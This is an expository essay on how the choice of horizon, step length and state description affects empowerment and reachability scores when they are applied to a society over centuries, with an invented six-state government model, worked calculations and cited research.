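# Choosing the time horizon when empowerment and reachability are measured over centuries

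## What empowerment and reachability measure

Empowerment and reachability are two measures of how much an agent can still choose. Reachability describes which futures the agent's actions can bring about from its present situation within some stretch of time, called the horizon. Empowerment, measured in bits, describes how well those actions pick out one future from the rest within the same horizon. Researchers in robotics and machine learning developed both measures for small worlds, such as a simulated robot in a maze, and for horizons of a few moves. More recently, people who study the risks of artificial intelligence have begun to apply related measures to humans. Some of them write about humanity as a whole keeping or losing its options, where the relevant horizon is centuries. It is far from clear whether a measure that works for a robot's next ten moves still means much over that long,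 or which horizon to choose.

### A society with six states

The vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use it to design agents that avoid needless damage. The model has a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, and a transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$: the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. (It also has rewards and a discount factor, which can wait.)

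Take an invented society in which only the form of government ever changes. It has six possible states:

- **Custom.** Chiefs rule by unwritten custom. The society can call a Convention.
- **Convention.** Delegates draft a constitution. They can found a Republic or hand power to a Junta.
- **Republic.** The citizens can recall the Convention.
- **Junta.** The officers can pass power to a Dynasty or to a single Party.
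- **Dynasty** and **Party.** Either can return power to the Junta, and that is its only exit.

In every state the society has three actions. It can hold, or it can attempt one of two changes. The state stays the same if the society holds or if it attempts a change for which the map has no exit. For now, transitions are deterministic, so every transition probability is either 0 or 1.

The reachable set is the set of states the society can bring about within the horizon. In each row of the table, the first two columns together give the reachable set at two steps, and the whole row gives the reachable set at three steps.

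| Present state | Reachable in one step | Added by the second step | Added by the third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | Custom, Convention | Republic, Junta | Dynasty, Party |
| Convention | Convention, Republic, Junta | Dynasty, Party | none |
| Republic | Republic, Convention | Junta | Dynasty, Party |
| Junta | Junta, Dynasty, Party | none | none |
| Dynasty | Dynasty, Junta | Party | none |
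| Party | Party, Junta | Dynasty | none |

From Custom the society can reach all six states in three steps, though once it leaves Custom it can never go back. Once a Junta takes power, only three states are reachable at any horizon. This is a small model of lock-in (an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before). Because the society has the option to hold, it can arrive at a state early and wait, so the states it can reach within three steps are the same as those it can occupy after exactly three. Without that option, the two sets could differ.

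### From messages to empowerment

Empowerment borrows its mathematics from the theory of communication. Imagine a chronicler abroad who learns only which state the society is in after two steps, and who wants to work out what the society did to get there. Mutual information is the average amount by which that one observation reduces her uncertainty about the actions. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. For an input $X$ (the actions) and an output $Y$ (the resulting state) the formula is

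$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}.$$

The fraction compares the chance of a result after a particular input with the chance of that result overall. If the input makes no difference, the fraction is always 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the chronicler learns nothing.

How much the chronicler learns depends on the society's habits. Starting from Custom, the society has nine possible sequences of two actions. Four leave it in Custom, three in the Convention, one in the Republic and one under the Junta. If it picks among the nine with equal probability, the chronicler gains about 1.75 bits on average. If it picks so that the four end states are equally likely, she gains 2 bits, and no other habit would give her more. That maximum is the channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs can produce. It depends only on the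 channel, which here is the map, and not on the society's actual habits.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), proposed to treat an agent's body and surroundings as a channel of this kind. The agent sends a message by acting, and what it senses afterwards is the message as received. Their n-step empowerment is the capacity of the channel from a sequence of $n$ actions to the state that follows it:

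$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid S_t = s).$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $A^n$ is the sequence of $n$ actions starting at time $t$, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on such sequences. In this version the agent chooses the whole sequence in advance and does not react to events along the way.

When outcomes are certain, empowerment depends only on the number of states the agent can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive this in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject. The actions fully determine the resulting state, so the mutual information equals the uncertainty about that state when the actions are unknown. That uncertainty is greatest when all the reachable states are equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of their number. In Klyubin and colleagues' simplest example, an agent on an endless grid can step in four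 directions or stay put. It can reach five cells in one move, so its one-step empowerment is $\log_2 5$, about 2.32 bits.

The same rule converts the table above to bits. Two reachable states give 1 bit, three give 1.58, four give 2, five give 2.32 and six give 2.58. Custom therefore has an empowerment of 1 bit at one step, 2 bits at two steps and 2.58 bits at three. On a map like this one, empowerment and the size of the reachable set can each be calculated from the other.

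Because the formula takes a maximum, empowerment measures what an agent could do, which may be far from what it does. A society that never amends a law can still have high empowerment. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish potential empowerment, which is the quantity above, from effective empowerment, which is the information that an agent's actual behavior puts into the future. They compare potential empowerment to a hiker who stays on a summit from which many trails lead down, and effective empowerment to a hiker who takes one of the trails. Everything below concerns potential empowerment.

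### When outcomes are random

Empowerment and reachability differ when chance affects outcomes. Suppose the delegates at the Convention must choose between a Republic and a Junta in a single vote, and that the vote has a one-in-ten chance of producing the result they didn't choose.

Which states the delegates can reach depends on how strictly reachability is defined. On the loosest definition both governments are reachable, because either may follow. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a stricter definition that counts only states the agent can reach with probability 1 in exactly $t$ steps. By that standard the delegates can reach neither government in one step. Krakovna and colleagues treat reachability as a matter of degree. With no discount and no time limit, their measure is the highest probability of ever getting to the state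 under any policy. For the Junta that value is 1, because delegates who get a Republic by accident can recall the Convention and vote again until they succeed. For the Republic it is 0.9, because they cannot return from the Junta to try again. Listing the reachable states in a random world therefore requires a threshold for how probable success must be before a state counts.

Empowerment needs no threshold. With votes that never miscarry, the delegates' one-step empowerment is 1 bit. At an error rate of 10 percent it falls to 0.53 bits, at 25 percent to 0.19, and at 50 percent to zero. In that last case a vote for the Republic still ends in a Republic half the time, so a Republic is perfectly possible. The vote simply has no bearing on it. Reachability is about whether the society can attain a state, empowerment about how reliably its actions select one. (This example has a simple formula.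 For most noisy channels researchers find the capacity by repeated approximation on a computer.)

When the error rate reaches 100 percent, empowerment rises back to a full bit, because every vote yields the opposite of what the ballot says and so determines the outcome completely. Delegates who know about the reversal can get what they want by voting against it, while those who don't will get the wrong outcome every time. Empowerment is one bit in both cases because it measures how much the vote determines the outcome, whether or not delegates know how to use it.

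Empowerment measures influence in bits, which is different from the ability to get what one wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) examines how far the two can differ. It compares empowerment with a score for goal attainment, which combines the probabilities that a person would attain each of many possible goals if they pursued it. A high attainment score guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee a high attainment score, because a person can have unlimited influence over details that matter to none of their goals. In simulations of small random worlds, the scores compared were somewhat correlated, but they agreed on which state was best only about half the time. Very low empowerment is therefore a warning that a society may be unable to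 get what it cares about, but high empowerment is only weak evidence that it can.

### What a civilization has to be for the numbers to apply

Whoever designed the invented map chose who acts, which situations count as different, and how time divides into steps. Anyone measuring a real civilization has to make assumptions about all three.

The agent is the hardest of them to define. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that humanity has no defined seat of authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop, yet sometimes behaves as though it had all three. In the paper's example, scientists detected the thinning of the ozone layer, governments banned the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. Treating a society as one agent is therefore an idealisation that fits some episodes better than others. It also biases the result upward,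 because the maximum in the empowerment formula covers every possible sequence of joint actions, including those that would need a billion people to coordinate. For a society that coordinates badly, the formula gives only an upper bound. Adding up the empowerment of individuals does not solve this problem. Salge and colleagues describe work on several agents sharing an environment, where in some settings one agent can gain empowerment only at another's expense.

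The choice of states matters just as much. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, uses the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The result is the same if only the visible page counts, but different if the feeling in the hands counts too. The paper counts whatever the agent itself can perceive. In its experiment with a box that the agent can push, five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere when the agent does not perceive the box, but ranges from 5.93 to 7.79 bits when it does, depending on how near the box is.

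A society's states can be split by any number of trivial details. If we split each of the six states by whether the official year begins in January or March, and let the society choose the month along with any other move, every reachable set doubles in size and every empowerment value rises by exactly one bit, though nobody is freer in any sense that matters. Such a split can also change rankings. At two steps, the Republic and the Junta can each reach three states, but if only the Junta can set the calendar, it ranks higher.

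The same assumption includes knowing the starting point. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) consider an agent with four reliable moves on an endless grid. The agent has 2 bits of empowerment if it knows its position, but none if it has no idea where it is, because it then cannot predict where any move will lead.

The number of years a horizon covers also depends on the length of each step. A robot's step is one motor command. A society's step might be a four-year term of office, which would put the last column of the table twelve years ahead, or a twenty-five-year generation, which would put it seventy-five years ahead. None of these papers sets a step length for a society, and I doubt that any single length would suit, since a government can call a convention within months while a dynasty takes decades to establish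 itself.

The calculation also requires transition probabilities, which must be causal. Salge and colleagues stress in their introduction that one must know what would happen if the agent were made to act in a certain way, which can't be learned solely from a record of its past actions and what followed them. Engineers can run a robot through its moves many times to find out, but nobody can run such repeated trials with a constitution.

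This may be why a search of preprints from 2025 onward found no calculation of empowerment or reachability for an actual society. The search is only weak evidence that none exists, because it excluded older work and political science journals. The closest work proposes measures of human power for AI systems to use as objectives. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), by Heitzig and Potham, bases its measure on people's ability to bring about whatever conditions they might want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) has individual and aggregate versions, for both the present and the long term.

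### The ranking depends on the horizon

Suppose the delegates' votes are reliable again, and they must choose between founding the Republic and installing the Junta. They want to leave the society with as many options as possible. At a horizon of one step, the Junta has 1.58 bits of empowerment and the Republic has only 1. At two steps, both have 1.58. At three steps, the Republic has 2.32 bits and the Junta still has 1.58. Delegates who looked only one step ahead would choose the Junta to keep options open, and could never reverse that choice.

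These calculations describe the same two governments and differ only in horizon. A one-step horizon ends at the Convention, so it misses most of what the Republic can become. Salge and colleagues describe a milder case, in which an agent in a room with walls one step away has the same one-step empowerment as an agent on an open field. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) makes the general point that short-term and long-term empowerment will usually favour different actions.

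Two present states can therefore swap rank when the horizon changes, so a claim that one society has more futures open to it than another is incomplete without a horizon. On the map, three steps are enough to cover everything. For a civilization, the horizon might be ten years or a thousand, and the question is how to choose one when the choice may determine which society ranks higher.

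## How the values change as steps are added

A longer horizon gives an agent more sequences of actions to choose from, so n-step empowerment usually rises with $n$. There are two limits on how far. In a world without chance, each sequence ends in exactly one state, so a society cannot reach more states than it has sequences. With $|A|$ actions at every step, there are $|A|^n$ sequences of length $n$. The society also cannot reach more states than its description distinguishes, a number written $|S|$. In bits, the two limits are

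$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) \le n \log_2 |A| \quad \text{and} \quad \mathfrak{E}_n(s) \le \log_2 |S|.$$

Both hold in noisy worlds too, because mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about either the actions or the resulting state.

If a society makes one yes-or-no choice a year, the first ceiling rises by one bit a year and reaches 100 bits after a century. But if the society is fully described by 20 yes-or-no features, it has only $2^{20}$ states, about a million, and can never score above 20 bits. The two ceilings meet in year 20, so the remaining 80 years of choices cannot raise the maximum.

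Most worlds stay far below the first ceiling because many sequences of actions lead to the same place. On an endless grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells in $n$ steps. After 100 steps that is 20,201 cells, or 14.3 bits, against a ceiling of 232 bits. Going north and then east ends in the same cell as going east and then north, and going north and then south returns the agent to where it started. A society would resemble the grid if its reforms worked equally well in any order and its repeals left no trace, but it would gain bits faster if early decisions shaped what later ones could do.

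### Exactly n steps, or n at most

The formula for n-step empowerment uses the states a society can occupy after exactly $n$ steps. A cumulative count includes every state the society can reach within $n$ steps, so it never falls as $n$ increases. The two counts are equal whenever staying put is an option, as in a maze that Salge and colleagues describe.

Without that option, the exact count can fall. Suppose the invented society from the previous section had to change its government at every step. Starting from Custom, it would be in the Convention after one step, in the Republic or under the Junta after two, and in the Convention, the Dynasty or the Party after three. After four steps only the Republic and the Junta are possible again, and the sets for steps two and three keep alternating from then on. Empowerment over the first five steps is 0, 1, 1.58, 1 and 1.58 bits, and it never settles,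 even though the cumulative count reaches all six states at the third step. If the society starts from the Junta, empowerment alternates between 1 bit and zero, so an analyst who picked an even number of steps would conclude that the officers have no influence.

The exact count also falls when paths merge permanently, for instance when a stock runs out whatever the society does. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, simulate an agent that loses a unit of energy at every step and can never move again once it runs out. Its state changes even when it stays put. Societies are probably closer to this agent than to the one in the maze, since people age and soil erodes while a government does nothing. The two counts agree because a society is assumed to be able to hold still, which may be harmless over a few steps but is a strong assumption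 over centuries.

### From nearby walls to a flat map

Klyubin and colleagues introduced the maze, a ten-by-ten grid of cells with internal walls. Salge and colleagues compare its empowerment maps at several horizons. At one step, only the walls next to the agent matter, and the whole map contains just five values. At five steps, the map shows how central each cell is. The agent then has 3,125 possible action sequences, and its empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells).

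Klyubin and colleagues also found that cells with high empowerment tend to be a short average distance from all the other cells in the maze. If this were always true, a short-horizon calculation could replace one over centuries, but Salge and colleagues warn that the relation can't hold in general, because the world may be entirely different just beyond the horizon. In one experiment with a pushable box, it broke down wherever the box was too far away for the agent to reach in time. They tentatively suggest that local values track global ones only when the world has much the same structure throughout. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* contains the related objection that empowerment misses non-local information about an agent's control. A maze with evenly scattered walls has a uniform structure, but I see little reason to expect one in political history, where the rules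 for changing a government often change along with the government.

A longer horizon takes in distant parts of the world, but if it is too long, the differences between places disappear. With 100 steps, the agent can reach all 100 cells of the maze from any starting cell, so every cell scores $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which agents that know everything and can do everything see no structure in the world unless their power is limited.

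Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, found the same flattening in a simulated grid, where the 32-step map was almost uniform. They also trained agents to seek out cells with high empowerment, then trained them to reach particular goals. The first stage made the second faster, but the benefit shrank when the horizon was very short or too long. They suggest that the best horizon depends on the environment. This is decent evidence that flattening makes the measure less useful, but it comes from navigation in one small grid, so it doesn't indicate how many years would be right for a society.

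At intermediate horizons, the highest values can fall on passages between regions. Ji and colleagues computed empowerment in a room divided by a wall with a narrow opening. When the agent looked a couple of steps ahead on average, the high values included the middle of each half of the room. When it looked about twenty steps ahead, they lay along the opening. On the invented map, the Convention plays the role of the opening. At two steps its value is 2.32 bits, the highest of any state. At three steps Custom has a higher value than the Convention, and the Republic has the same value as the Convention.

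### What a very long horizon can still detect

The values rarely flatten completely, because most worlds contain places that an agent can enter but not leave. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, work through an example with three states, two actions and some randomness. They convert empowerment from a logarithm into an effective number of distinct outcomes, so that 1 means no influence (zero bits) and 2 means one bit. The table gives this number when the probabilities of the action sequences are chosen to maximize it, which is how empowerment is defined, and when all sequences are equally likely.

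| State | Choice of sequences | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | Best | 1.71 | 2.17 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| State 1 | Equal | 1.70 | 1.93 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.38 |
| State 2 | Best | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| State 2 | Equal | 2 | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| State 3 | Either | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

State 3 is an absorbing state, which an agent cannot leave. Nothing the agent does there makes any difference, so the state scores 1 at every horizon. State 1 starts with a lower score than state 2, overtakes it at two steps and then falls back towards it. To score above 2 in a world of three states, an agent must be able to end up in any of them, including state 1 itself. But the action that keeps it in state 1 works only nine times in ten, so the probability that it works five times in a row is only 0.59. By five steps, states 1 and 2 have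 almost the same score, though both still score higher than state 3.

In the rows for equal probabilities, the score for state 2 falls almost to 1 as the horizon grows, even though an agent there can still reach two distinct outcomes. This would happen if one action kept the agent in place and the other led into the trap, since 31 of the 32 five-step sequences would then end in the trap. Empowerment doesn't reflect how many sequences end there, because it is the maximum over all ways of weighting the sequences, including those that heavily favor the single sequence that avoids the trap. A society could therefore keep a full bit of empowerment over a long horizon even if nearly everything it might do led to lock-in.

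Suppose that nothing happens by chance and that the society can always stay in its current state. With a long enough horizon, the value of a state $s$ then depends only on $R(s)$, the set of states the society can ever reach from $s$. If the society can move from $s$ to $t$ and back, $R(s)$ and $R(t)$ are the same, so the move leaves the long-run value unchanged. If it cannot return from $t$, everything it can reach from $t$ was already reachable from $s$, but $s$ itself is no longer available. $R(t)$ is therefore smaller than $R(s)$, and the irreversible move lowers the long-run value.

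On the invented map, this leaves three values: 2.58 bits for Custom, 2.32 for the Convention and the Republic, and 1.58 for the Junta, the Dynasty and the Party. These values reflect only which regions the society can and cannot leave, and how many states it can still reach from each. Noise can erase even this information over long times, because it gradually removes the effects of early actions.

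A larger example shows how the horizon affects what the score can detect. In it, the society with 20 yes-or-no features can change at most one of them each year. In the second column of the table, every feature can change from the start. In the third, one feature is fixed for the first thirty years only. In the last, that feature can never change. The values are in bits.

| Horizon | All features free | One frozen for 30 years | One frozen for ever |
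|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.39 | 4.32 | 4.32 |
| 5 years | 14.41 | 14.02 | 14.02 |
| 10 years | 19.23 | 18.44 | 18.44 |
| 20 years | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| 100 years | 20 | 20 | 19 |

At a one-year horizon, the permanent loss lowers the value by only 0.07 bits, which is easy to overlook. At twenty years, the reduction is a full bit. However, the permanent and temporary freezes have the same score at every horizon of thirty years or less. Their scores differ at a horizon of a century, but the temporarily frozen society then scores the same as the free one, even though a generation would have lived with the restriction.

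Long horizons therefore detect true irreversibility well but rank everything else poorly. Neither a restriction that takes one year to undo nor one that takes ninety changes the final value. Two separate traps with the same number of states also receive the same value, however different life in them may be. Even the size of a permanent loss is a poor guide to its importance. Freezing one of the 20 features removes one bit whether the feature is the right to vote or the month in which the official year begins.

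### The cost of looking further

Calculating empowerment directly in a noisy world requires the probability of every end state for every sequence of actions. Each added step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of actions available. A yes-or-no choice every year for a century gives $2^{100}$ sequences, about $10^{30}$. According to Jung and colleagues, the computation their procedure requires grows with the square of the number of sequences.

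The computation needed for longer horizons affected the result of a simulation by Mylonas and Moreno-Bote. Their grid has five by five cells, with food in two opposite corners, eight moves apart. They gave the empowerment-seeking agent a horizon of five steps, and it settled near one food source and explored only the area around it, which they attribute to the short horizon. Ten steps would have let the agent take the other corner into account, but would also have raised the number of action sequences from 3,125 to nearly ten million, which they judged to require too much computation. Two other methods of choosing actions could use horizons of about a hundred steps because they build up long-run values by repeatedly updating each state from its neighbours. Empowerment with a fixed horizon can't be computed this way in their setting.

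When outcomes are certain, an analyst can reduce the computation by taking the states reachable in $n-1$ steps, applying each action once to each of them, and counting the distinct results. The amount of computation then depends on the number of states instead of the number of sequences, and a computer can easily handle a million states. But each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states, so this method would also be impractical for a description with 300 features.

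Salge and colleagues describe one approximation for the noisy case that looks a few steps ahead, keeps only the few action sequences that contribute most to empowerment, and then extends those. This makes longer horizons feasible to compute. However, the method selects sequences by what they achieve early, so over centuries it could discard a path whose value appears only later.

Jung and colleagues use a simpler method, holding each action constant for several steps. In their bicycle task, the rider has five possible actions, and each chosen action lasts for four simulation steps. Three choices then cover twelve steps with only 125 possible sequences, compared with about 244 million if the rider could choose a new action at every step.

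### Step length and detail

Measuring a society in generations instead of years changes the result. A century contains about 36,500 days, 100 years or four generations of 25 years. With one yes-or-no choice per step, the available actions limit the score to 36,500 bits, 100 bits or 4 bits. If the society is described by 20 yes-or-no features, the maximum score is 20 bits with daily or yearly steps but only 4 with generational ones. Daily steps overstate the possibilities of any society that can't change its constitution in a day, while generational steps leave out every reform that one government passes and the next repeals.

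Step length also determines how soon every state on the map has the same value. A society that can change one of its 20 features at each step can reach every combination after 20 steps. That takes 20 days if a step is a day, 20 years if it is a year, and 500 years if it is a 25-year generation. A century is therefore more than enough time for a society that can change a feature every year, while one that needs a generation for each change can make only four.

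Jung and colleagues point out that the horizon, the length of a step and the amount of noise all interact. When the noise is small compared with the distance between outcomes, nearly every outcome counts as distinct and all states score close to the maximum. Large noise makes the outcomes overlap, and the differences between actions disappear. They had no general method for balancing the three and chose the values by trial and error for each task.

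Describing the society in more detail raises the state ceiling, which delays flattening. With 300 yes-or-no features and one yes-or-no choice a year, empowerment over a century can be at most 100 bits, far below the state ceiling of 300 bits. But too much detail also flattens the map. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that can sense every action it has taken. Each sequence of actions then leads to a different state, so empowerment has the same value everywhere, the logarithm of the number of possible sequences.

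The equivalent for a society is a perfect archive. If the state of the invented society included a record of every attempt to hold or change, with one action a year, a century would score 158 bits under both the Junta and Custom, so the score would no longer show the lock-in. Because the archive only grows, no state would ever recur, and every decision would count as irreversible, including a decision to do nothing. A long horizon can reveal lock-in only if states are described coarsely enough for a society to return to an earlier one.

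## Who acts, when, and when the result is read

In every calculation so far, the society acts at every step up to the horizon, and an observer reads the society's state right after the last action. That suits a robot, which is still the same agent at its tenth move. Over a century, though, hardly anyone who acts in the first year is alive to act in the last. Empowerment over a century could therefore mean what successive generations can bring about if each acts in turn, or what the people alive today can still determine long after they have stopped acting. For the same society, the two answers can be nearly opposite.

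### Three numbers in one horizon

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, give a formula that separates these questions. They call it generalized empowerment:

$$\mathcal{C}^{T_e,T_a,\Delta T}(x_0) = \max_{p(\vec a \mid x_0)} I\big(X_{T_a+\Delta T},\ldots,X_{T_e};\; A_0,\ldots,A_{T_a-1} \mid x_0\big).$$

Here $x_0$ is the present state, the $A$s are actions and the $X$s are the states that follow. The maximum is again over all ways of choosing the actions. The three indices are:

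- $T_a$, the action window: the number of steps at which the agent acts.
- $\Delta T$, the lag: the number of steps between the end of the actions and the start of the reading. At a lag of zero, the reading starts with the state that directly follows the last action.
- $T_e$, the last step at which anyone reads the state. The observation window runs from step $T_a + \Delta T$ to step $T_e$.

Ordinary n-step empowerment is the case where $T_a = T_e = n$ and the lag is zero. Tiomkin and colleagues use steps of a millisecond and a horizon of half a second in their pendulum simulations. If each step is a year, "a horizon of a century" could mean any of the following.

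| Question | $T_a$ | $\Delta T$ | $T_e$ | Steps read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can a society that acts every year bring about by year 100? | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| What can people who act only in the first year still determine 100 years later? | 1 | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| What difference do those people make to the whole period? | 1 | 0 | 101 | 1 to 101 |

When an agent acts once, early on, and the result is read much later, empowerment is also related to Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which small differences between trajectories grow or shrink.

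A longer observation window may not show whether the founders' influence lasts. Suppose the observer sees the full state, and the future depends on the past only through the present state. Once the founders have stopped acting, all their influence on later years passes through the first state she reads, so she learns nothing more about what they did from later readings. If she watches from the first year to the last, the score therefore measures only their influence on the first year, and it would be the same if every trace of them vanished in the second. To find out whether their influence lasts, she has to wait before she starts reading.

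Extra readings help if each one is unreliable. When each reading is wrong one time in ten, a single reading provides 0.53 bits of information about a choice between two options, while three independent readings taken while the state stays the same provide 0.86 bits.

### How chance erases a founding choice

In this example, founders choose between a federal and a unitary constitution. Their choice takes effect with certainty, and then they stop acting. In each later year, there is a small probability that events change the constitution in force to the other type. $F$ is the founders' choice, and $X_n$ is the constitution $n$ years later.

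What an observer can learn about $F$ never increases with time. Someone who knows both $X_n$ and $X_{n+1}$ knows no more about the founders than someone who knows $X_n$ alone, because the extra year added only chance. Someone who knows $X_{n+1}$ alone can't know more than someone who knows both. Therefore

$$I(F; X_{n+1}) \le I(F; X_n).$$

This is the data-processing inequality. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) states that no post-processing of an observation can increase the information about its source.

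The inequality alone allows the information to stay constant forever. A stronger version applies when chance disturbs every state. *Characterizing Dependence of Samples along the Langevin Dynamics and Algorithms* (2024) includes a lemma that bounds the fraction of the information that remains after each step by a number called the contraction coefficient. Forgetting at a uniform rate means that this coefficient is at most some number $\eta$ below 1 every year, so at most $\eta^n$ of the original information remains after $n$ years.

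To see the size of the effect, suppose the constitution flips with probability 1% a year. That is equivalent to a 2% chance each year that events toss a fair coin to decide the constitution afresh, since half of those tosses leave it as it was. The probability that no toss happens in 100 years is $0.98^{100}$, or 0.133. If at least one happens, the constitution is equally likely to be either, whatever the founders chose. The probability that it differs from their choice is therefore

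$$q = \frac{1 - 0.98^{100}}{2} = 0.434.$$

The founders' empowerment at this lag is one bit minus the uncertainty that chance has introduced:

$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q) = 1 - 0.987 = 0.013 \text{ bits}.$$

With a flip probability of 0.01% a year, $0.9998^{100}$ is 0.980, $q$ is 0.0099 and the uncertainty is 0.080 bits, so the founders keep 0.92 bits. An observer who guesses that the founders chose the present constitution will be right 57% of the time in the first society and 99% in the second.

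| Chance of a flip per year | After 1 year | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

A century at the lower rate erases about as much as one year at the higher rate. A lag of 100 years is therefore long or short only in comparison with the rate of change. (Both rates are invented. How fast real societies leave a state, and whether AI could change that, are empirical matters.)

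The example also shows how tight the general bound is. For a two-way choice that flips with probability $p$, the contraction coefficient is $(1-2p)^2$, which is 0.9604 when $p$ is 1%. After 100 years, the upper bound on the surviving information is 0.018 bits, and the actual amount is 0.013 bits.

Founders can help protect their choice from chance by writing it into many institutions. Suppose twenty institutions each hold a copy, and each copy flips independently with probability 1% a year. After 100 years, the twenty copies together carry about 0.2 bits about the founding choice, compared with 0.013 bits for a single copy. But each copy still fades at the same rate, so in the long run having twenty delays the loss by only about 74 years.

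It helps more if only one institution at a time is exposed to change. *Positive-rate PCA and IPS with stationary Bernoulli measures are rapidly forgetful* (2026), a mathematical study of noisy systems with many parts, proves contraction inequalities for parts that do not interact, both when all of them update at every step and when only one, picked at random, does. If events can reach only one of the twenty institutions a year, each faces a twentieth of the risk, and even a single copy keeps 0.72 bits for a century.

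### When the starting point stops mattering

Forgetting also affects a society that never stops acting. Suppose that each year, whatever the society does, there is a 2% chance of an upheaval that draws its next state from a fixed probability distribution. Take two societies that start in different states and follow the same plan. Once an upheaval has given both the same draw, their prospects are identical. The probability that no upheaval has occurred is 13% after 100 years and about 0.004% after 500, and the probability of any outcome can differ between the two societies by at most that much. Their 500-year empowerment is therefore almost the same, wherever they started.

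Scores can therefore become uniform even when no society can reach every state. They then reflect only the last few decades of action, so an analyst who uses them to compare two present-day societies learns almost nothing about how the societies differ.

The argument depends on every state being exposed to the same lottery. Information theorists measure this exposure with the Doeblin coefficient. To calculate it, they find the lowest probability of reaching each possible next state from any present state, and add these up. For the two constitutions with a 1% flip, it is 0.01 + 0.01, which is the 2% chance of a fresh toss. *Doeblin Curves* (2026) notes that a positive coefficient may be a strong assumption, and that when it is zero, existing techniques based on it can't easily show that information shrinks at all.

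If the founders can put the society into either of two permanent traps, meaning states it can never leave, the coefficient is zero and their choice keeps its full bit of empowerment for ever. If there is only one trap, and every other state has some chance of falling straight into it, the coefficient is positive and the founders' empowerment sinks towards zero, because every society ends up in the trap. So when founders have no long-run influence, their successors may be free or may all be trapped.

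### What founders keep, successors lose

Whether a constitution flips because of a war or a referendum makes no difference to the founders' score, because both break the link between their choice and the later state. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, model agents in a shared world this way, treating each agent's own actions as the signal and everyone else's as noise. Their agents act at the same time and interfere with one another. Between generations, only the later generation interferes with the earlier one. The successors' actions are noise for the founders, but the founders' choice is already settled when the successors act, so it is part of the situation they inherit.

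To compare the founders with their successors, suppose the successors cause every flip. Each year the living population picks a constitution and tries to install it, succeeding with a fixed probability. If the attempt fails, the old constitution stays. For the founders' column in the table below, the successors are equally likely to want either constitution, whatever the founders wanted. The last column shows the successors' empowerment if they act every year for a century. All values are in bits.

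| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Founders, read 100 years later | Successors, acting for 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.013 | 0.71 |
| 0.5% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 0.02% | 0.92 | 0.011 |

The middle column rises as the last one falls. In the bottom row, the founders have almost as much influence over the following century as possible, while everyone born afterwards has next to none. An analyst who reported the 0.92 bits as a measure of how open the society's future was would have it backwards, because the founders' lasting influence is high precisely when their successors are locked in.

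The conflict arises because the constitution in force after a century is a single yes-or-no fact, so all the generations together can determine at most one bit. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) generalize empowerment to any window of actions and any window of observations, and let the agent respond to what it observes along the way. They show that, for a fixed pattern of behavior, the information a long window of actions carries into later observations equals the sum of what its parts carry, if each part counts only what it adds to the parts before it. Since there is only one bit to divide, any share the later generations take is unavailable to the founders.

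The two columns need not add up to one bit, because they treat the successors' behavior differently. The founders' score is based on how the successors actually behave, while the successors' score is based on whatever behavior would give them the most influence.

This difference matters when successors are content with what they inherit. Suppose they could replace the constitution in any year with certainty, but want to so rarely that the constitution flips with probability 0.01% a year. The founders again have 0.92 bits at a lag of a century, yet the successors have a full bit at any time. The founders can therefore have a high score whether their successors cannot change the constitution or don't wish to.

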